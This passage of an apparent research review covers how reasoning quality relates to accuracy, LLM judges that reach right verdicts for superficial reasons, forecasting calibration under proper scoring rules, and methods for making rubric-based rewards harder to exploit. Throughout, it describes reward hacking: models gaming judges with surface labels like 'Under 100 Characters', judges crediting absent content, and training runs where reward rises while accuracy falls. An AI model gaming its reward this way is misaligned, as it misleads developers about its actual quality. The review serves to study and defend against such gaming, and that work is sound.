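Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by comparing different attempts at the same question. They collected 16 attempts per question from ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They subtracted the question's average feature value and average accuracy from each attempt's own values, then measured how the differences correlated. A long attempt at a hard question therefore counts as long only if it is longer than the average attempt at that question.

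They also had a language model draw each piece of reasoning as a diagram of steps and mark the ones in branches that the reasoning later abandoned:

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

| Feature | Relation to accuracy within a question |
|---|---|
| Length | Shorter reasoning was more accurate for most models |
| Share of text spent reviewing | Less reviewing went with higher accuracy for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in mathematics |
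| Failed-step fraction | A lower fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects |
| Clear motive for each review | No consistent relation |

Feng and colleagues counted a model's motive for checking as clear if it gave a specific reason, such as a mismatch between two results. A generic reason, such as wanting to make sure, earned half credit. Stated reasons didn't consistently predict a right answer, though a rubric writer might well make them a criterion.

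Choosing the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction from 64 attempts also raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 points compared with a random choice. The researchers call this causal evidence, but any feature that predicts accuracy would help with selection, whether or not it affects the reasoning.

Their editing experiment is better evidence of cause. They took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted an abandoned branch and had the model continue from that point. Deleting the last such branch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%, so failed attempts may harm later reasoning even after the model abandons them. But the experiment had no control that deleted an equally long stretch of other reasoning. Every example had ended in a wrong answer, so removing almost any late part might have helped.

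Even a good predictor can fail at the extremes. On another set of mathematics problems, picking the shortest Qwen attempt, or the one with the least reviewing, reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen those problems in training.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee good written reasoning either. *Filtered Reasoning Score* compares two models that each solved 63.6% of the problems in a math benchmark. The rubric scores for the reasoning in their most confident solutions differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

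### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human graders to catch judges that pick the better answer because of a surface feature. They split each human explanation into separate points, had the judge list its reasons, and used a language model to match the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human point, so a single broad remark couldn't earn credit for several.

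In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100, which the human graders took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the graders. o3's explanation included that the other response broke the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the graders' four points. o3-mini's explanation matched none of them. It listed as strengths the winning response's emoji and its labelling of the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters", but included no check of their length.

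Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones almost 50% less. Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the human points. The mismatch doesn't make the rest of their reasoning unsound, because two careful people would also list different reasons.

A judge's reasons matter more when the judge supplies the reward for training. An o3-mini judge that credits the label would teach a model to print "Under 100 Characters" above advertisements of any length. Its verdict was right in the original case only because the label happened to appear on the better response. During training, the model can add the label without shortening the text, so the label no longer identifies the better response.

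Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. The researchers compared this with a method that multiplies a score for the verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by a score for the reasons. The reasons score higher when more of them match the human graders' reasons and when the matches come earlier in the list. If the human graders made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score for the reasons is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

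| Judge | Human points matched, general tasks | Human points matched, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% |
| Trained on verdicts | 21% | 17% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. After training with the combined reward, almost none did. Both methods earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training, so a developer watching only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

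The researchers then used the two trained judges to train other models. The model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the gap was two points, within the margin of error. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

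### How much a rubric helps

A general rubric may do little to correct these biases. Soumik asked judges to score answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the correct or human-preferred verdict on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary comparisons, and on LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing.

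| Judge | MT-Bench, no rubric | MT-Bench, rubric | LLMBar, no rubric | LLMBar, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |

Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the largest is a decline for Llama on the answers designed to mislead. Criteria such as completeness and depth may even favour a long, elaborate answer. The typed decision models also had general criteria and an instruction to ignore length, but emotional tone still swayed them.

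Asking the judge to reason before its verdict seems to help more. It reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also suggests that judges rely less on length and order when they reason first. A specific warning can help too. When Wang, Lou and colleagues told judges to check claims of authority, average accuracy on chemistry questions with a false authority rose from 39% to 53%, close to the 55% the judges had scored without the false authority.

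The best evidence for rubrics comes from criteria written for the particular question. In RubricBench, where the worse response was often longer or better formatted, human-written criteria helped judges far more than criteria the judges wrote themselves. How well a rubric protects against surface features therefore seems to depend on whether its writer knew what a good answer required.

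## Does well-structured reasoning produce accurate and calibrated forecasts?

Forecasting is a clean test of reasoning because the forecaster writes the reasoning before anyone knows the outcome, and the outcome doesn't depend on how good the reasoning looked. In mathematics, by contrast, rubric writers often start from the right answer, so some of the agreement between rubric scores and correctness is built in.

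The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p. The forecaster scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so on average:

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

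The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state the probability honestly.

If q is 0.7, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who states 95% can expect 0.0625 + 0.21, or 0.2725. Yet both could give the same reasons and meet a criterion such as "states a probability and what would change it". Checking which outcome each forecaster thought more likely wouldn't distinguish them either.

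A single outcome can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an honest forecaster says 70% while an overconfident one says 95%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the honest forecaster does better, with 0.49 against 0.9025. The honest forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 54 independent questions like this one. Because single outcomes are so noisy, even a very good measure of reasoning will be only weakly related to the accuracy of single forecasts.

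### Sixty patterns in human forecasts

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether the reasoning in people's forecasts predicts their accuracy. They took 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from a world politics tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, keeping only those with a written explanation of at least ten words. The median explanation was 35 words.

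The researchers listed 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted how nearly all of them would relate to accuracy. They expected forecasts to be more accurate when they showed "Statistical Reasoning", such as looking up how often similar events have happened. They expected "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simple one, to go with worse forecasts. GPT-4o then scored each forecast and its explanation on every pattern, giving 0 if the pattern was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present.

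To combine the scores, they used a form of regression that gives no weight to patterns that add little. They fitted the weights on some of the data and tested them on the rest. The weights were therefore based on how accurate forecasts had been, unlike those in most rubrics, which reflect someone's opinion of what matters.

The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against the median of recent forecasts by other people, and 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season. For older methods, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 36 individual patterns that were clearly related to forecasters' accuracy, 34 did so in the predicted direction.

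The pattern with the largest positive weight was agreement between the explanation and the stated probability. For example, an explanation that calls an event unlikely shouldn't come with a forecast of 60%. For single forecasts, extreme confidence had the largest negative weight. The pattern closest to "states what would change it" is "Conditions to Update", in which the forecaster names future developments that would trigger a new forecast. The researchers expected it to correlate with accuracy, but it received no weight for either single forecasts or forecasters. It may still be related to accuracy, but it added nothing useful once the other patterns were known.

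### What the correlations allow

A correlation of 0.19 is too weak to justify much trust in a single explanation. If scores and accuracy both followed a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

However, other ways of predicting the accuracy of single forecasts are no better. In a comparison across seasons, single-forecast accuracy had an average correlation of 0.16 with the pattern score and 0.13 with the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. The previous season's accuracy was clearly better at predicting a forecaster's average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the pattern score. The pattern score is therefore most useful when a forecaster has no track record yet.

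The pattern score is also more useful for identifying weak forecasts than the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. The lowest group's Brier scores were worse than the crowd's by an average of 0.13, and the third-lowest group's by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by just 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, as opposed to individual forecasts, accuracy rose across the whole range, but again most steeply at the bottom. The catheter checklists had a similar limit.

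This limits how much the score can improve a group forecast. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best explanations. This improved the group forecast only slightly over using all thirty, especially when they took the median, which already reduces the influence of bad forecasts. Choosing people by their average pattern score over the season worked better.

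The forecasters also had no reason to aim for a high pattern score, because the researchers finished the list of patterns about ten years after the tournament, although some forecasters had learned the good practices behind several of them. Training a model on the score would reward it for matching the patterns, which it might do by mentioning a base rate without using it. The correlations can't show how well the score would track forecasting accuracy after such training.

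### What human readers rewarded

During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some explanations from 1 to 5. Their instructions referred to a checklist of good practice, which included comparing similar cases and considering other people's views. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with accuracy for 5,190 explanations, each rated by at least three people.

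The ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score on the same explanations. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's length. Length had almost no correlation with single-forecast accuracy, either in this sample (−0.03) or in the full set (magnitude below 0.01). It correlated modestly with forecasters' average accuracy (0.24), possibly because committed forecasters both write more and forecast better.

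The raters usually gave higher marks to patterns that went with accuracy and lower marks to patterns that went with errors. Their main mistake was in how much weight they gave each pattern. In an analysis of all the patterns and length together, length had the largest influence on the ratings, while extreme confidence, the best predictor of a bad forecast, had almost none. A rubric can have the same problem if its criteria are sensible but their weights don't match their importance.

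The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters, because they saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the explanation agreed with the stated probability, which was the most heavily weighted pattern. They also disagreed a lot with each other, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.33.

Human readers did better in a second test, in which Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the old tournament, without refitting them, to 42,809 explanations from a newer study.

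| Correlation with accuracy | Pattern score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, old tournament | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Forecasters, old tournament | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Single forecasts, new study | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Forecasters, new study | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the new study, people rated how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts, and their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the patterns did. But the ratings also correlated at 0.53 with the square root of the explanation's length. So there is stronger evidence that readers reward length than that they can't recognise a good forecast.

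The new study also helps rule out the possibility that GPT-4o may have given better marks to explanations that pointed the right way because its training data included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events. The newer questions were settled in summer 2025, and its training data ended in October 2023, so the data couldn't have included those outcomes.

### Teaching people to use the patterns

If good reasoning patterns cause good forecasts, teaching people to use them should improve accuracy. The tournament's organizers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who took the course with 199 who had no training.

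The course led people to write longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words compared with 29.0 for those who didn't take it. Their explanations also scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and the use of facts, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, scoring −0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where 0 is the average forecaster.

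The course may still have had a modest benefit, since the sample was too small to rule one out. The trained group was noticeably more accurate in one of the three seasons, though that difference could have been chance. But the overall result shows why a correlation between a pattern and accuracy is weak support for rewarding the pattern. Good forecasters may use more statistics because they understand the question better, and teaching others to include statistics won't necessarily give them that understanding.

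### Asking models to draw the causes

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *WORLDREASONER*. They asked six models about events whose outcomes were already known, set a simulated date for each question, and hid any article published on or after that date. Researchers can then score a forecast at once instead of waiting months, but a model may remember the outcome from training.

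Without any search tool, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2% of the 120 test questions, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its training data ended. Memory probably explains much of the gap, though the excluded questions may also have been easier. For every model, the researchers kept only questions that opened after its training data ended, which left 525 model-question pairs.

In some conditions, the models also had to build a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which events lead to others. The researchers compared each model's graph with a reference graph that another system had built after the outcome was known. Key-event recall is the share of the five most important events in the reference graph that also appear in the model's graph.

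| Condition | Accuracy | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no graph | 58.7% | not defined |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search only | 68.8% | not defined |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |

Search clearly helped, but adding a request for a graph reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell and Brier scores worsened for all six models, though GPT-5.4's Brier score barely changed (0.181 to 0.182). The overall drop is 23 correct answers out of 525, and the models answered overlapping sets of questions, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the drop is evidence against the idea that more explicit structure reliably improves forecasts.

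The graphs recovered some key events, which a reader can check. Chi and colleagues describe this as an improvement in reasoning, but models that only searched may have found the same events. Those models produced no graph, so they had no recall score. Adding search to graph-building raised recall from 4.9% to 9.8%, but without a score for search alone, these results can't show whether building graphs helped models find more events.

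In the condition that combined search and graphs, correct forecasts still had better-grounded graphs. Their key-event recall was 10.8%, compared with 8.0% for incorrect forecasts. The gap was larger for source precision, which is the share of the model's sources that also appear in the evidence collected after the outcome. Source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. With search alone, it differed by only about two points.

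These findings are compatible because a question with clear, well-reported causes is easier both to diagram and to forecast. Good graphs can therefore accompany correct answers even if drawing them doesn't help. The researchers suspect that the last step is the difficult one, when the model has to weigh conflicting causes and turn them into a probability. A graph can show that a court ruling makes a merger less likely without showing whether the merger's probability should fall to 60% or 20%.

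The measure of reasoning has problems too. All the recall figures are low partly because an event counts only if its wording is similar to the reference and its date is within seven days. A more flexible comparison of wording raised recall with search and graphs to 14.2%. Some key events may also have happened after the simulated date, so even an excellent forecaster could only have guessed at them. When people checked 492 events in the reference graphs, they accepted 68.3% and rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. Grading with hindsight can therefore penalize sound reasoning because the forecaster couldn't have known something or because the reference is wrong.

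### A rubric for model forecasts

*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, by Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorized the answers. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Every model receives the same news sources and current market prices, and gives a probability for each possible outcome.

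Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the models' reasoning on 100 of these events, using a rubric with five parts, each scored from 1 to 5: choosing sources, extracting evidence, combining that evidence, turning the reasoning into a probability, and recognising uncertainty. The table compares the grades with the models' results on the same events. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

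| Model | Rubric average | Uncertainty grade | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.74 | 0.166 | 0.036 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.186 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 3.75 | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.87 | 0.196 | 0.153 |

Rubric scores and Brier scores ranked the five models in almost the same order, with only Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped, and the two models with the lowest grades for uncertainty were also the worst calibrated. These results are fairly favorable to the rubric, but five models is a very small sample, and a generally stronger model will tend to both write better explanations and make better forecasts. The rubric average also hides large differences in calibration. Grok 4 scored slightly higher on the rubric than Claude Sonnet 4, although its calibration error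 was more than twice as large.

Market prices also complicate the comparison, because models that saw only the prices did almost as well on average as models that also saw the news. A model could therefore make a good forecast by staying close to the price, whatever reasons it gave.

The researchers compared the judge's grades with human grades on 170 forecasts, and more than 94% of the human grades were within one point of the judge's. But most models averaged between 3 and 4, so a judge that gave nearly every forecast the same grade could also stay within a point. The typical difference between the human and the judge was about 0.4 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the table. Averaging over many events reduces random errors, but not any consistent preference the judge has for one style of writing.

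Yang and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on better reasoning, especially on combining evidence. But asking for better structure doesn't seem to be enough. In one experiment, they gave 12 models or settings a prompt that asked for explicit, structured reasoning, and compared the forecasts with those from the ordinary prompt. Brier scores improved for six and worsened for six, with an average change of less than 0.001. They suggest that the prompt mostly produced an organised summary of a forecast the model would have made anyway.

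Two well-explained forecasts can differ even when they draw on the same sources. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o put the chance of a Madrid win at 70% and a draw at 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash put them at 79% and 13%. Both explanations described Madrid as the stronger team but mentioned that it had line-up problems and was still adapting to changes. In GPT-4o's explanation, these problems made a draw more likely, while in Gemini's, Madrid's strengths outweighed them. Both explanations could reasonably get full marks on a rubric, and only results over many such matches could show which model weighs the evidence better.

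### Rewarding calibration itself

If the goal is a well-calibrated probability, developers can reward that directly. Damani and colleagues trained the better calibrated of their two models this way, by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10% confidence.

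Under the Brier formula, a model can't earn more by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating no confidence in them. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model honestly states q, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². An answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0, one with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.49. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it claims 95% confidence in the answer with a 70% chance, its expected reward drops to 0.7 − 0.2725, or about 0.43.

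Some scoring rules that favour honesty lack this property. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. If this rule replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

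The training also improved calibration on unfamiliar kinds of questions, though by much less. Damani and colleagues tested both models on six sets of such questions. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.46, while training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21. That is still a large error, far above the 0.03 on familiar questions. All of these questions had known answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work for future events.

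In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested calibration rewards on forecasts. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from the news, showing it only information from before each forecast date, then tested it on 965 others. The reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, not on how the reasoning looked.

They compared five scoring rules, all of which give the best expected score for reporting one's actual probability estimate. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors. If an event happens after the model gave it a 1% chance, a forecast of 5% would have improved the Brier score by only 0.08, but the logarithmic score by 1.6. Of the two "beta" rules, Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The last column is measured in tokens, which are words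 or pieces of words.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Every rule improved both accuracy and calibration. Training on the Brier score more than doubled the model's advantage over a forecaster who always gave the base rate. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so that forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018, and the model trained on the Brier score beat it by 0.039.

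Longer reasoning was not associated with better calibration. The model trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error and wrote less than the untrained model. The one trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about six times as much and was the worst calibrated of the trained models. That rule may be a poor fit for these questions, since most events were unlikely and it gives little weight to the difference between 5% and 10%.

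The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between rules could be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues also didn't grade the reasoning, so the explanations could have become better or worse by a rubric's standards. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to forecast better without any reward for well-structured reasoning.

Neither of these studies trained a model against a rubric. Gunjal, Mahmoud, Goel and their colleagues did, but they measured rubric scores, benchmark results and readers' preferences, not calibration, so their experiments don't show whether rubric training makes stated probabilities more or less reliable. A criterion that accepts any stated probability doesn't reward a model for changing 95% to 70%. To measure the effect, researchers could train one copy of a model on a reasoning rubric and another on the Brier score, then compare their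 probabilities for events whose outcomes were in neither model's training data.

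## What makes a rubric score harder to raise without a better answer?

Calibration rewards score a forecast against what happened, but most questions graded by rubric have no such outcome, so developers have to make the rubric score itself harder to exploit. They can repair the criteria before training or change them while the model learns. If the answer can be tested, they can also give credit for reasoning only when the answer passes. Grouping the criteria isn't enough, because it doesn't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

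### Repairing the rubric before training

A rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for such gaps in advance. The model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task in some important way, and describes the failure. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the failure is real and serious. If it is, the system rewrites the rubric and keeps the change only if the flawed answer now loses credit and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

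The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so longer lists don't explain the gain. Much of the gain came from having the attacker write a deliberately bad answer. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to make them bad.

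They also trained small models on the rubrics and tested them on HealthBench's hardest conversations. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.9% before training, 29.6% after training on the original rubrics and 32.2% after training on the repaired ones. Physicians wrote the test criteria, so the model hadn't trained against them. But the test judge came from the same family as the training judge, and training lasted fewer than 50 updates. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment on medical questions, the stronger judge's score didn't peak until around step 240, so these runs were probably too short to show whether repair prevents a later decline. The attacker and the quality judge were also the same model, so any fault it doesn't recognise stays in the rubric.

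Rubrics can also fail to separate good answers from excellent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why this matters in training. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

A smaller β lets training move the model further. If β is 0.1, an answer scoring 0.9 gains about 55 times as much weight as one scoring 0.5. The trained model therefore writes mostly high-scoring answers, so misranking those answers does far more harm than confusing bad answers with mediocre ones. In the researchers' calculations, once training had moved the model a moderate distance, ranking only the top 10% of answers correctly was nearly as good as ranking all of them correctly.

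To rank the best answers more accurately, they collected answers from strong models, scored them with the current rubric and had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring ones. GPT-4.1 turned the differences into new or sharper criteria, and they repeated the process. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging.

| Rubric | Picks the better of two strong answers | Picks the better of two weaker answers | HealthBench score after training |
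|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question | 40.3% | 66.2% | 30.0% |
| Refined on four pairs of excellent answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 33.5% |
| Same, with answers from more models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 35.1% |

"Better" here means preferred by GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics. Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3% isn't worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may just reflect fewer ties. The HealthBench gain is stronger evidence because it is based on physicians' criteria. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

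Comparing excellent answers mostly shows what else a good answer could include. In medicine, only 6.6% of the refinements added a penalty or prohibition, and comparing weaker answers produced more refinements of this kind. The method therefore does little to fix the shortage of absence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Deliberately bad answers, like the ones in *Rubric Armor*, are a better source of such criteria.

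### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric repaired before training won't cover every fault that training will produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide only requires the answer to say that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks, but comparing it with a more focused answer could expose the padding.

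The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on everyday requests and used AlpacaEval to measure how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Written by people, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
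| Written by people, plus criteria from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The new criteria improved the adjusted rate by 2.4 points, about the same as adding fixed general requirements. Comparing with the original model instead of the previous step's model did slightly better, at 31.5%. In a separate run on expert questions, the new criteria raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more right answers out of 198.

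Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves the criteria unchanged but removes a new random 30% or 50% of them from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns credit only some of the time.

They measured exploitation in two ways. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's, and overclaim is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. In the table, all columns except the first show averages over steps 400 to 600.

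| Subject and rubric | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's later score | Gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science, half hidden | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak scores with and without dropout were much closer, so a developer who stops training at the right time gains less from dropout. The medical gain of about two points could be chance. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, and when they repeated one dropout run, with a smaller model on medical questions, the two results differed by 3.1 points.

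Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same thing, hiding each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they are hidden as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. But the largest gain came from the setting with repeated runs, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

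Dropout also can't add criteria the rubric lacks, so a fault that the full list omits goes unchecked in every selection. Over many steps, dropout rewards the same things as the full rubric, with more noise.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses cases where a judge gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit to an answer that only says guidelines vary between regions.

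One experiment tested how often judges give credit for a criterion when the answer lacks the required content. GPT-5.5 was told to delete that content from 1,000 answers that had earned the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to delete would inflate the first two figures, but the judges clearly reacted to its removal much less than they should have.

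MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 1 in three ways and counts only the lowest score:

credit = min(requirement satisfied, content present, claim supported)

One method gives an answer the lowest of its scores, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails most often. A language model also proposes clearer wording for a criterion. The method keeps the new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

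On PubMedQA, a set of fixed-answer questions about medical research, MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models. Its lead over the best of three other training algorithms was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each setting had one run. The evidence for adapting the rubric is stronger on HealthBench's hardest conversations, where freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score on the accuracy criteria by 3.2 points.

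Yet a model trained on the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0% on those criteria, compared with 10.6% for ordinary training and 13.0% for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the criteria help most when they match the model's current errors. If so, a developer can't run the method once and reuse the finished rubric for other models.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer passes

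When a program can check the answer, developers can make credit for reasoning depend on the result:

reward = outcome + outcome × reasoning score

The outcome is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A right answer with a reasoning score of 0.6 gets 1.6 in total, while a wrong answer gets 0, however convincing its reasoning looks. If the reasoning score were added regardless of the outcome, a wrong answer could get up to 1.

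*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run with such added rewards, in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It argues that adjusting the weights doesn't fix this. A large enough weight on the outcome would ensure that right answers score higher than wrong ones. But when every attempt at a problem fails, the attempts still differ only in their reasoning scores, so training favours the failed attempt with the most convincing reasoning.

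*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conditional reward on programming problems, giving credit for reasoning only when the program passed every test. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% across several benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on test results alone, and 58.5% after training with the conditional reasoning reward. When the researchers added the reasoning score whether or not the program passed every test, the score approached its maximum within 50 steps while performance stalled.

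The reasoning scorer picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 test pairs. Even a scorer this mediocre can apparently help when it can only rank programs that already work.

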